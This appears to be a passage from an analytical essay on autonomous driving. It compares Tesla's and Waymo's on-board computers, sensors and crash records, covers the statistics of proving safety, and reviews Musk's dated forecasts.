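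Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can fetch from memory each second, measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s). If data arrives too slowly, the arithmetic circuits sit idle and a high TOPS rating is of little use.

Whether a chip runs out of arithmetic capacity or memory bandwidth first depends on how often a network reuses its parameters. Nvidia's network was convolutional, so it used each of its 250,000 parameters about 100 times per image. A large transformer that generates a path step by step may use a parameter only once per step, then have to fetch it again for the next. Such a network can use all of a chip's memory bandwidth while most of the chip's arithmetic circuits are idle.

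The table below compares some on-board computers. The bandwidths of Tesla's computers come from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) and Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026), which give different figures for AI4, the successor to HW3. Electrek also gives the bandwidth of Nvidia's Thor, and the brokerage site Webull gives Thor's speed. The figure for Tesla's unreleased AI5, from HardverFokusz's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026), is the least certain.

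| Date | Computer | Speed | Memory bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Carnegie Mellon's Navlab | 100 MIPS, roughly 0.0001 TOPS | – |
| 2007 | Boss, winner of the Urban Challenge | Ten dual-core processors | – |
| 2016 | Nvidia Drive PX | Lane-following network used about 0.0016 TOPS | – |
| 2019 | Tesla HW3 | 144 TOPS | 68 GB/s advertised, about 28 GB/s in practice |
| 2023 | Tesla AI4 | – | 224 or 384 GB/s |
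| 2025 | Nvidia Drive AGX Thor | Up to 1,000 TOPS | About 273 GB/s |
| 2026 | Waymo's sensor chips | 160 TOPS each, or "over 1,000" in Waymo's announcement | 160–273 GB/s |
| 2027 or later | Tesla AI5 | 2,000–2,500 TOPS | – |

Computing speed grew about 1.4-million-fold in the roughly 24 years from Navlab to HW3. At Dickmanns's rate of tenfold every five years, it would have grown about 60,000-fold. The comparison is crude because one 8-bit multiplication is much less work than a typical instruction on a 1990s processor. But designers made neural-network chips so fast partly by accepting simpler arithmetic.

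### How a large model trains a small one

Distillation lets a small network in the car learn from one that is too large to fit there. Waymo adapts one large model into three teachers, each with its own student. One student drives, one simulates traffic, and one looks for faults in the driving. Only the driving student has to fit in the car, but the other two also need to be small, because Waymo runs them over hundreds of millions of simulated miles.

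A student can learn more from a teacher than from the original recordings. Suppose a human driver at the intersection in Mesa waited for the van to pass. The recording contains only the decision to wait. A teacher might give waiting a probability of 0.7 and going a probability of 0.3, and from these numbers the student can learn that the gap was borderline. In the usual form of distillation, training minimises

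−Σ *q*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

where *q*(*a*) is the teacher's probability for action *a*, *p*(*a*) is the student's, and the sum runs over all the possible actions. It is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The teacher can also provide probabilities for scenes that no human ever drove through, including simulated ones.

Waymo says distillation gives its student models "much better scaling laws", but it publishes no curve. The claim is plausible, but a student model still has to run on the car's computer, and more computing there also helps. Vanhoucke's slides for Waymo list a separate scaling law in which performance rises with the amount of computing used while the network runs.

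Waymo also saves time by separating urgent work from work that can wait. A fast network combines the camera, lidar and radar readings. A slower vision-language model, trained with the help of Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the fast network may detect nothing in the way, but the slower model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route.

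### Tesla's HW3

Tesla has twice promised that a computer would be enough for self-driving and later turned to a newer one. It began selling "Full Self-Driving" with its second-generation hardware, and when that proved too weak, it refitted those cars with HW3 (Electrek, 2025). Musk announced the free upgrade in March 2019 in a post, reproduced by Teslarati, that said the sensors and wiring could stay. From then on, Tesla told buyers that every car had all the hardware it needed.

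The refit came close to testing the effect of on-board compute alone, because the cameras stayed the same while the computer became much faster, although Tesla also kept rewriting the software. Seven years later, the cars still needed a human to supervise them. On an earnings call in April 2026, Musk said that HW3 "simply does not have the capability" to drive unsupervised, because its memory bandwidth, which he called "the choke point", was only one-eighth of AI4's.

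Tesla had previously attributed HW3's shortcomings to self-driving needing more computing than it had expected. At the shareholders' meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk instead blamed a fault in a third-party component of the controller for the chip's internal network. He said the designers had intended HW3 to have about one-third of AI4's bandwidth, but the fault reduced it to one-eighth. The fault affects about 4 million cars built between 2019 and 2023.

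#### What the missing bandwidth costs

If a chip has to read every parameter from memory each time it runs a network, its bandwidth sets a ceiling on the network's size:

largest network in gigabytes = bandwidth / runs per second

IT之家 gives AI4's bandwidth as 224 GB/s, and one-eighth of that is 28 GB/s.

| Chip | Bandwidth | Ceiling at 10 runs a second | Ceiling at 30 runs a second |
|---|---|---|---|
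| HW3 with the fault | 28 GB/s | 2.8 GB | 0.9 GB |
| HW3 as advertised | 68 GB/s | 6.8 GB | 2.3 GB |
| AI4 | 224 GB/s | 22.4 GB | 7.5 GB |

One gigabyte holds a billion 8-bit parameters. HW3 could therefore run a network of at most 2.8 billion parameters ten times a second. In practice the network would have to be smaller, because camera images and intermediate results also use the same connection. Parameters that stay in the chip's own small memory don't count towards this limit.

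Electrek's figure of 384 GB/s for AI4 would put the faulty HW3 at 48 GB/s and its ceiling at 4.8 GB. The lower figure for AI4, 224 GB/s, fits Musk's account better. He said the designers intended HW3 to have one-third of AI4's bandwidth, and the 68 GB/s that Tesla advertised in 2019 is 30% of 224 GB/s but only 18% of 384 GB/s.

Each AI4 chip has 16 GB of memory, so a network running ten times a second would be limited by room for parameters before bandwidth. Musk said in April that a revised version, AI4 Plus, will double the memory and raise computing speed and bandwidth by about 10%. At the new bandwidth of roughly 246 GB/s, a chip could read its full 32 GB fewer than eight times a second. The revision would therefore suit a large network that runs less often, such as one that interprets unusual scenes, better than one that has to react quickly.

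Electrek suspects that AI4 will prove inadequate, as HW3 did, because Tesla is upgrading it despite saying it is good enough. Musk gave a more mundane reason for the upgrade, which could be true even if Electrek is right. He said AI4 will eventually be so old that a factory would stay open only to make it, so Tesla plans to switch to newer memory.

#### How much the fault explains

In April, Tesla proposed building small factories to refit the cars. Schock's *Tesla HW3* (2026) reports that the plan has now been effectively abandoned. Owners are getting a cut-down version of the software that still needs supervision, and Musk has raised the possibility of a discount on a new car, as WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) also reports.

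Musk's explanation suits Tesla because it blames a supplier rather than a sales promise. He didn't name the supplier or say when Tesla discovered the problem. Even if he is right about the fault, a sound HW3 might not have been enough. It would have had a ceiling of 6.8 GB, less than a third of AI4's. Whether AI4 can support a viable robotaxi depends on how Tesla's fleet performs.

HW3 is still good evidence that on-board compute can limit a particular design. Tesla chose not to use lidar or HD maps, so its networks have to work out more from camera images. HW3 also shows the risk of treating "computing power" as a single number. Tesla advertised it as capable of 144 trillion operations per second (TOPS), but it was limited by the supply of data to the circuits that perform those operations.

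### Were the networks simply too small?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked in an online forum how many parameters the networks in a Tesla have, to within a factor of ten. The best answer was about 119 million. It came from multiplying the 23.9 million parameters of Inception v3, an image-recognition network, by five, because a 2019 blog post had described Tesla's network as five times as large. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,500 times the estimate for Tesla.

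This led to an explanation for why self-driving lagged behind other uses of AI. Neural networks get better as they get bigger. Language-model companies could make theirs a thousand times bigger by buying more machines, but a car's network had to fit on one low-power chip and respond immediately. Perhaps self-driving disappointed people for so long because its networks were tiny, and it would work much better if engineers could make them a thousand times bigger.

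Someone objected that a chip uses very little energy compared with the motor. The battery calculations earlier in this section partly support that objection, since Tesla could have used a computer that drew ten times as much power, though not a hundred times as much. Another participant suspected that the cars' networks were small because Tesla used much larger ones in its data centre to label data and supervise training. Waymo now describes a similar approach.

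If the argument is right, the methods were adequate and the cars lacked only the computing power to run them, which favours the compute-only account. The argument's predictions can be tested against the evidence.

#### Waymo's older cars

Waymo has run a driverless service on car computers from around 2020, which should have been impossible if the argument were right. It introduced its fifth-generation hardware, on the Jaguar I-Pace, in March 2020 (Waymo (2020)), and its sixth generation began driving without anyone at the wheel only in February 2026 (Waymo (2026)). By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven well over 100 million miles without a driver. Most of the fleet were still I-Paces in August 2026.

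Waymo says it has increased its raw on-board computing power 20-fold in eight years, about half the increase that Dickmanns's rate would give. If the growth was steady, its cars of 2020 had about a tenth of the computing power of the newest ones. They may still have had much more than HW3, and Waymo could have upgraded some of them since. Because they had lidar and HD maps, their computers also didn't have to do some of the work that a Tesla's network does. So the older fleet shows that car computers were powerful enough for some robotaxis, but not that they were powerful enough for a design with only cameras and no detailed maps.

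#### The best size for a driving network

If the argument is right, driving networks should also improve greatly as they grow. For planning, how much a larger network helps depends on the training data. In Waymo's scaling experiment, the best driving network was about a fiftieth the size of the best language model for the same training compute. With the recordings Cruise had, its networks improved little beyond about 100 million parameters. GIGAFLOW's planner is even smaller.

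A car's computer can easily run planners of that size. The largest network in Waymo's experiment had 118 million parameters, almost exactly the forum's guess for Tesla. With 8-bit parameters, running it ten times a second takes about 1.2 GB/s, or 4% of the faulty HW3's bandwidth. Rereading every parameter for each of 20 steps along a path would take 23.6 GB/s, which is most of HW3's bandwidth but only about a tenth of AI4's.

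Perception supports the argument better, because Waymo and Nvidia both found gains from enlarging the networks that process sensor data. But neither company tested anything close to a thousandfold increase, and *DriveVLA-W0* reports that an older driving network hardly improved when it was made 140 times as large.

Having to use small networks probably did hold Tesla back in its later years with HW3, when its engineers wanted to run models that the chip could not supply with data fast enough, but this is a poor explanation for the field as a whole. In 2019, a network of 119 million parameters running ten times a second used only about a twenty-fourth of what HW3's bandwidth allowed. That left room for larger networks, although arithmetic may have been the tighter limit for convolutional networks processing several cameras.

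### Scaling or invention?

Car chips are hard to classify as either computing power or new technology, because they supply computing power but also had to be invented. Waymo's new chip is an example.

Waymo's announcement in August 2026 mentioned over 1,000 TOPS, and Bloomberg compared that figure with Nvidia's latest systems. The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list* explains that the comparison is misleading because Waymo's figure covers chips that mainly process sensor data before the rest of the system plans what to do, whereas Nvidia sells a complete driving computer. Waymo still buys processors from Nvidia and AMD.

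The figure is also hard to reconcile with the Hot Chips talk. Each car has two of the chips, which at 160 TOPS apiece would total 320 TOPS. The larger figure may include less precise arithmetic, or other circuits on the same chip, but Waymo had not said what precision it was for. Its engineers argued at the conference that a chip's speed on real networks matters more than its rating.

Much of the design serves that aim. The chip has no caches and takes no branches, so each calculation follows a fixed schedule and takes a predictable time. It has its own 64 MB of memory, and the software divides each network into pieces that fit there, which reduces the memory traffic that severely limited HW3. It starts processing a camera image after the first few hundred lines arrive, and it can process only the parts of the image that a network needs. Dickmanns saved computation in 1985 by searching only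 where he expected to find an edge, and 40 years later Waymo has built a similar method into its hardware.

Tesla specialises its chips differently. In TweakTown's *Elon Musk says Tesla's next-gen AI5 chip is 40x faster than AI4*, Musk credits AI5's gains to knowing exactly what the chip doesn't need to do. Tesla removed the conventional graphics processor and the image signal processor, a circuit that cleans up raw camera data, whereas Waymo designed its own image signal processor. Tom's Hardware quotes Musk as saying the 40-fold gain is "by some metrics", so the headline figure doesn't hold for all of them. AI5 is going into robots and data centres before cars.

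Specialised car chips are real inventions, but they provide more computing for a given amount of power, space and money. A general-purpose chip that was fast and energy-efficient enough could run the same networks and drive the car equally well. Specialised chips therefore count as scaling under the test of whether more computing power could have replaced the invention. They are much more like the weak kind of enabling advance, which makes a result possible sooner, than like lidar, which supplies measurements that no processor can.

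Tesla, Nvidia and Waymo each designed chips for driving after neural networks had become the main workload, and the Chinese carmaker BYD has built one for a car that costs $10,000. Because several companies arrived at the same idea separately, cheap computing and a large market probably made it inevitable, as in the weak compute-only account. The designers also needed to know which networks the chips would run, so the chips came after the methods.

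Robotaxis also did not need a chip like Waymo's, which is only in its sixth-generation cars. Waymo had already logged more than 100 million driverless miles when the first of those cars drove without a human at the wheel.

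## Comparing the fleets on the road

Waymo and Tesla have spent years taking opposite approaches to building robotaxis. Waymo combines cameras, lidar, radar and HD maps with separate safety checks. Tesla relies on cameras, one end-to-end network and far more recorded driving. We can compare their fleets by the standard that matters, which is driving with nobody on board and rarely crashing. But this isn't a controlled experiment, because the companies differ in many ways besides their technology.

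### The two designs

In Waymo's ten lessons, published in August 2026, Thirumalai explains how the company has kept its sensors and maps while changing much of its software. Thirumalai says its early specialised modules became a "modular spaghetti" that was impossible to maintain at scale. Waymo now prefers a few large models, an approach that "lets the data, rather than brittle human priors, determine what is relevant." Sutton likewise argues against building human knowledge into AI systems.

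Waymo, however, doesn't rely on a single network. A separate AI-based program checks every path that the driving models propose against traffic law and physical limits, and rejects any that risks a collision. Thirumalai calls this layer non-negotiable because engineers can't easily tell how a single network reached a decision. The maps also give Waymo a head start in validating its software for a new city before it carries passengers there.

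Tesla's robotaxis have cameras but no lidar or radar. The company's earlier software used neural networks to interpret the images, but programmers wrote much of the code that decided how the car should respond. In early 2024, Tesla's release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving announced a single end-to-end network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, later argued that human judgement is hard to write down as rules. For example, a driver who comes to a large puddle may do best in the oncoming lane if it is empty. He also objected that the designers of a modular system have to decide in advance what information the perception module passes to the planning module.

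Tesla's training recordings come from customers' cars. Miller recounts that in 2019 Karpathy described a "data engine", in which engineers identify a situation that the software handles badly, collect similar examples from the fleet, retrain the network and send it back to the cars. By then Tesla had collected over a billion miles of driving, and Waymo about 10 million. Tesla's cameras and computer added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a car, while a Waymo may have carried more than $100,000 worth of equipment.

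### Cameras against lidar

Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" at the same 2019 event. Karpathy argued that people drive using only their eyes and brains, and that road builders designed signs, signals and markings for human vision. A large enough network trained on enough examples should therefore be able to drive from camera images. If he is right, data and computing power can replace lidar.

Some geometry helps to explain what they would have to replace. An object appears in slightly different positions in the images from two cameras. If the cameras are a distance *b* apart, the focal length is *f* pixels and the object's position differs by *d* pixels, its distance is

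*z* = *f* × *b* / *d*

and an error of *e* pixels in the measured difference causes a distance error of about

*z*² × *e* / (*f* × *b*)

Suppose the cameras are 30 centimetres apart, the focal length is 2,000 pixels and the error is half a pixel. For a van 20 metres away, the distance error is about 33 centimetres. For a van 100 metres away, it is more than 8 metres. A good lidar is accurate to within a few centimetres at either distance.

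A trained network can do better by recognising the van. At 100 metres, a van two metres tall is 40 pixels tall in the image, so a half-pixel error changes the distance estimate by only about 1.25 metres. But the calculation also requires the van's real height, and if the network overestimates that by 10%, its distance estimate will also be 10% too high. More training data should improve height estimates for common vehicles, but it will probably help less with odd objects that rarely or never appear in the data.

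Cameras also need outside light, while lidar supplies its own. Miller describes fatal crashes in Florida in 2016 and 2019 in which Teslas on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit the sides of white lorries. Investigators found that the vision systems failed to detect the lorries against a bright sky. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating four crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. These cars required an attentive driver, and their software is now old. The crashes show a weakness of cameras, but they don't show whether better neural networks can overcome it.

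Waymo's cars had lidar and radar for all of their 200 million miles. That record shows that combining cameras with lidar and radar works, but not how the same software would have driven without lidar. Waymo therefore overstates the evidence when it says these miles make it "clear" that cameras alone are not enough. Training and testing the same models with and without the lidar readings would be more informative.

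### The size of each fleet

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with nobody at the wheel or supervising on board | 271.3 million by the end of June 2026 | About 2 million by the end of September 2026 |
| First million such miles | Reported in February 2023 | Announced in September 2026 |
| Where it operates | 13 or 15 US areas, by different counts | Austin and a few other cities |
| Fleet | About 4,000 cars | About 20 without monitors in June 2026, more since |
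| Help from remote staff | They supply information | They can also drive the car |

Aguilar Prieto (2026) gives the count of 13 areas in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, and Potter gives the count of 15 in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo provides more than half a million passenger trips a week. In July it was preparing to remove the human specialists from its cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. It also plans to open in London, Munich and Singapore.

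Tesla began offering the public rides without a safety monitor in Austin in January 2026. According to *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026), about 20 of its cars were running without monitors in early June, and Texas had registered 42 Tesla robotaxis and 577 Waymos. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that Tesla's whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors by August.

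Tesla's unsupervised mileage has grown fast since then. The company reported a total of 380,000 miles in late July and one million on 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). That day it also began using the Cybercab, a car built for the service, in Austin. The total approached two million by the end of September (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). Tesla therefore drove about a million miles that month, while Waymo averaged roughly 17 million a month in the first half of the year.

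Both fleets still depend on remote staff. A Waymo car in a confusing situation can send a remote worker a request for information, and Waymo says an independent audit found that its cars still qualify as autonomous. Tesla's remote staff can take over the driving. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, at least two of the Austin crashes happened while remote staff were driving. Requests for help per mile would be a good measure of how much the software can do alone, but US crash reports don't include this figure.

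### Waymo's crash record

Waymo counts the crashes it has reported to NHTSA, whoever was at fault, and divides by its driverless miles. It then compares this rate with the human benchmark described earlier, which it adjusts for the streets and districts where its cars drive. The result for all miles up to June 2026 is:

| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
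|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals allow only for chance in Waymo's count. They treat the human rate as exact because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so chance affects their rate less. Waymo had only three serious crashes, so one or two more would change the result noticeably, but not nearly enough to remove its advantage.

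Earlier peer-reviewed papers found similar reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. The first, covering 7.1 million miles, found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes. The second, covering 56.7 million miles, found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In the latest data, Waymo had 15 such crashes involving injury, where human drivers would have had 404. Rear-end collisions were only 48% lower, probably because a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind.

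The comparison depends on several choices, but none seems to matter enough to reverse the result. Without Waymo's allowance for unreported human crashes, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Some Waymo cars drive with nobody inside to injure. But airbags deploy with or without passengers, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

Some human drivers are in old cars without automatic braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that compared Waymo with both recent human-driven models and all human-driven cars. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than the recent models. The reductions were only slightly larger against all human-driven cars.

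The percentage reductions vary between cities mainly because the human crash rates do. Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Some of that variation may come from differences in how often people report crashes, so the 90% reduction in San Francisco is less certain than it looks.

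### Tesla's crash reports

Tesla has published no comparable analysis of its robotaxis, so outsiders rely on what it reports to NHTSA. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, including minor ones, but not how many cars they run or how far those cars travel. Nobody can therefore calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to close this gap.

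Tesla's reports had other gaps. For most of a year, Tesla was the only robotaxi operator to black out every description of what had happened in a crash. NHTSA also opened an audit after finding that Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they occurred.

EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (February 2026) divided 14 reported robotaxi crashes by an estimated 800,000 miles to get one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla estimates that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because the robotaxi reports include slight contacts that most drivers would never mention.

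Tesla later released the descriptions, which Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces. The 17 crashes took place between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor on board:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward | 7 |
| A dog or a reversing car moved into the Tesla's path | 2 |
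| The software hit a stationary object | 5 |
| A punctured tyre touched a kerb as the car pulled over | 1 |
| A remote worker drove the car into a fence or barricade | 2 |

The stationary objects were a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck. All five collisions happened by January 2026, or about one every 160,000 miles on EVXL's mileage estimate. Five minor collisions are weak evidence about lidar, although a camera-only car would be expected to have trouble with small and irregular objects. Better software might have avoided these collisions with the same cameras, but the monitors may have prevented other crashes.

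Tesla's record without monitors is shorter and better than its record with them. In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief cited "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Tesla reported two crashes from mid-June to mid-July, and in both a human driver hit a stopped or parked Tesla without injuring anyone (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*).

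Tesla's much larger claims, such as that Full Self-Driving is ten times safer than a human, are about customers' cars with a human supervising. The senators point out in their letter that Tesla compared crashes that set off airbags in its own cars with national data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category. Tesla also compared its mostly new cars with the whole American fleet. Its claims are therefore weak evidence of how its robotaxis perform.

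### How many miles prove a car safe?

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock worked out the mileage problem in 2016 in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. If a fleet has *F* fatal accidents per mile on average, the chance of none in *n* miles is

e^(−*Fn*)

To be 95% confident that the fleet's rate is below *F*, we need that chance to be 5%. Solving for *n* gives about 3/*F*. At the American death rate of the time, that was 275 million miles, which would have taken 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about twelve and a half years.

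The same formula gives much shorter distances for more common events. The first three rows below use Waymo's human benchmarks for Austin, where both companies operate:

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.25 | 0.9 million |
| Crash that deploys an airbag in any vehicle | 2.32 | 1.3 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.17 | 18 million |
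| Death, US average for 2025 | 0.011 | 272 million |

Tesla's 380,000 miles were too few for any of these claims. Even with no injuries, they could only show that the injury-crash rate was below about 7.9 per million miles, more than twice the human benchmark. Its two million miles could support a claim about injuries if Tesla published the crashes and mileage for each city, but they can't yet support one about serious injuries.

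Waymo has driven enough miles to show that it has fewer injuries, airbag deployments and serious crashes than human drivers on city streets. It says it can't yet draw a conclusion about deaths alone. That would take 272 million miles with no deaths, about 431 million with one death, or about 572 million with two.

The number of miles needed also depends on the size of the safety advantage, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) pointed out. At the 2025 death rate, a fleet that was 80% safer than human drivers would need about 570 million miles to have at least an 80% chance of proving that it was safer at all. A fleet that was 20% safer would need around 13 billion miles, which would take Waymo about 65 years at its early 2026 pace.

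These formulas assume that the fleet's risk stays the same, but both companies keep changing their software. Waymo combines the miles from all its versions because dividing them would leave too few for a reliable comparison. Good results from last year's software give some reassurance about this year's, but don't prove that it is safe. City miles also don't prove that the cars are safe elsewhere. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads it has already mapped, and Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and appreciable snow.

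### Cruise and Apollo Go

Comparing Waymo with two other fleets helps separate the effect of its sensors from that of everything else the company does. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, also used cameras, lidar, radar and HD maps, and it ran driverless cars in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared the two fleets' crash rates using reports to regulators. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles in its driverless pilot, while Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot and 63.9 after it began full service.

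Estimated crash rates for human ride-hail drivers ranged from 15.5 to 50.5, and Cruise looked worse than even the highest estimate. The counts include minor crashes, and Cruise had driven only about 750,000 miles to Waymo's million, but the fourfold difference between the two companies is too large to be due to chance.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise's lidar and maps were not enough to produce a viable robotaxi, which makes it harder to credit Waymo's sensors for all of Waymo's success.

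Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, is a more successful example of the same broad design. In November 2025 Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week and a total of about 140 million driverless kilometres (87 million miles). Its purpose-built car, the RT6, carries several lidars and costs less than $30,000. That weakens the argument that a robotaxi with lidar must be expensive, though the low price is partly due to lower manufacturing costs in China. Outsiders can't easily compare Apollo Go's safety with Waymo's, because China has no public crash database like NHTSA's.

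The price of the car is also only part of a robotaxi's cost. Wang Haojun, chief financial officer of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, told 刘 that charging, insurance, maintenance, parking and remote staff make up a large share of the total. He said a company that cuts only the price of its cars gains little. Tesla's savings on sensors may therefore matter less than the company first suggested.

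### Work zones and the freeway ban

*California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) describes Waymo's largest recent setback, which involved no collision. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. It issued a software recall for 3,871 vehicles and resumed freeway rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

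California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them but continued its service on city streets. Three months before the ban, another state regulator had approved Waymo's expansion to Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

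These incidents would not appear in a crash comparison, even though a car entering a closed lane could kill a road worker. They also show that Waymo's approach has gaps. Dickmanns's VaMP had difficulty with construction sites in 1995, and some Waymo cars still drove into a closure despite having colour cameras, lidar and vastly more computing power than VaMP had.

The cause isn't public, so it is too early to blame the HD maps, as Musk's 2019 argument would suggest. A map does become misleading when workers close a lane, but Waymo's cars also encounter temporary closures on city streets, where they continue to operate. The repeat in November shows that the recall didn't solve the problem. A fix that came from training on more examples would count in favour of scale, while one that relied on new map updates or another safety check would count in favour of system design.

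### Sensors, scale or a head start?

The best evidence that Waymo's sensors and system design mattered is that the company opened driverless rides to the public before Tesla did, with much less data. If data and computing power were all that mattered, Tesla should have been first by a wide margin. Waymo opened its rides in 2020, when Tesla had recorded about a hundred times as many miles, and Tesla followed in January 2026, a little over five years later.

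Many of Tesla's miles, though, came from drivers using Autopilot on motorways, where a network can learn little about unprotected left turns. Its 2020 cars also used the HW3 computer, whose limited memory bandwidth restricted the networks they could run. The result therefore shows that good sensors and maps can make up for a shortage of data, but not whether enough data could make up for a lack of lidar.

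Waymo's own software provides evidence for scale. The company already had a working service when it chose to replace many specialised programs with a few large models. Rebuilding them was risky and expensive, so its engineers must have expected a considerable benefit. But Waymo's first driverless rides came before much of this change, and its safety advantage hasn't obviously grown since. Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than human benchmarks over its first 7.1 million miles and 82% fewer over 271 million, though the benchmarks changed in between, so small differences mean little. The larger models may still have helped Waymo keep its crash rate low as it expanded to more cities.

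Several other differences could explain Tesla's delay:

- **Start date.** Google began in 2009 and took about eleven years to offer public driverless rides. Tesla began fitting its cars with hardware for self-driving in 2016 and took a little over nine. Tesla wasn't slow by this measure, although it started after AlexNet and could learn from other companies' work.
- **Goal.** Google's team switched to fully driverless cars around 2013. Tesla earned money from a supervised product, which had 1.74 million subscribers by September 2026, so it had less need to remove the human.
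- **Caution.** Waymo limits its service to areas that it has mapped and tested. Tesla began with a handful of cars and expanded slowly, which may reflect doubts about its software or simply prudence.
- **Cities.** Phoenix has wide streets and little rain. Comparing the companies within Austin would remove most of this problem.
- **Money.** Tesla was hardly short of it, with $2.76 billion of research and development spending in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but that also paid for work on cars and robots.

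Tesla's supporters reply that five years is a short delay if its approach then spreads faster. In *Cybercab Scale-up* (2026), the roboticist Chris Paxton sees some evidence for this. Tesla's driver assistance already works in many countries, and Wayve, whose system also relies on end-to-end learning, drove through 90 cities in 90 days. Humans supervised those cars, so the drives showed that the software can handle unfamiliar places, but not that it can do so safely alone. Tesla now says that customers' own cars will drive unsupervised in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

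Austin will probably provide the first fair comparison between Waymo and Tesla. Waymo has 0.52 injury crashes per million miles there. If Tesla's true rate is the same, it will need to drive roughly 20 million miles in the city to show that its rate is less than double Waymo's, even if we treat Waymo's figure as exact. For the comparison to be fair, Tesla would also have to publish its mileage, keep safety monitors out of the cars, and continue driving at night and in heavy rain, when cameras work worst.

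A good result would refute the claim that robotaxis need lidar, at least on streets like Austin's. Lidar would then look like a weak enabling advance that brought robotaxis forward by about five years. If Tesla's crash rate instead levelled off well above Waymo's while its data and computers kept growing, the case for lidar would become much stronger, especially if most of the extra crashes happened in glare or darkness. A decision by Tesla to add lidar to its robotaxis, or by Waymo to remove it, would also be evidence about whether they need it.

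## Forecasts and the testimony of engineers

The comparison in Austin will take time, but since about 2015 people have been predicting how self-driving would turn out. A dated forecast tests the reasoning behind it, because the forecaster has to commit before knowing the outcome.

### Musk on data, cameras and chips

In December 2015 Elon Musk expected complete autonomy "in approximately two years", according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. He has made similar predictions almost every year since, including these:

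| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without human help by the end of 2017 | Did not happen |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020 |
| January 2021 | Cars that drive more reliably than people that year | Did not happen |
| January 2025 | Unsupervised service in Austin by June | Opened on time with safety monitors; rides without them began in January 2026 |
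| January 2026 | Driverless cars in dozens of major cities by the end of the year | Eight metropolitan areas by early December |
| December 2026 | Software that can drive unsupervised everywhere in 2027 | Open |

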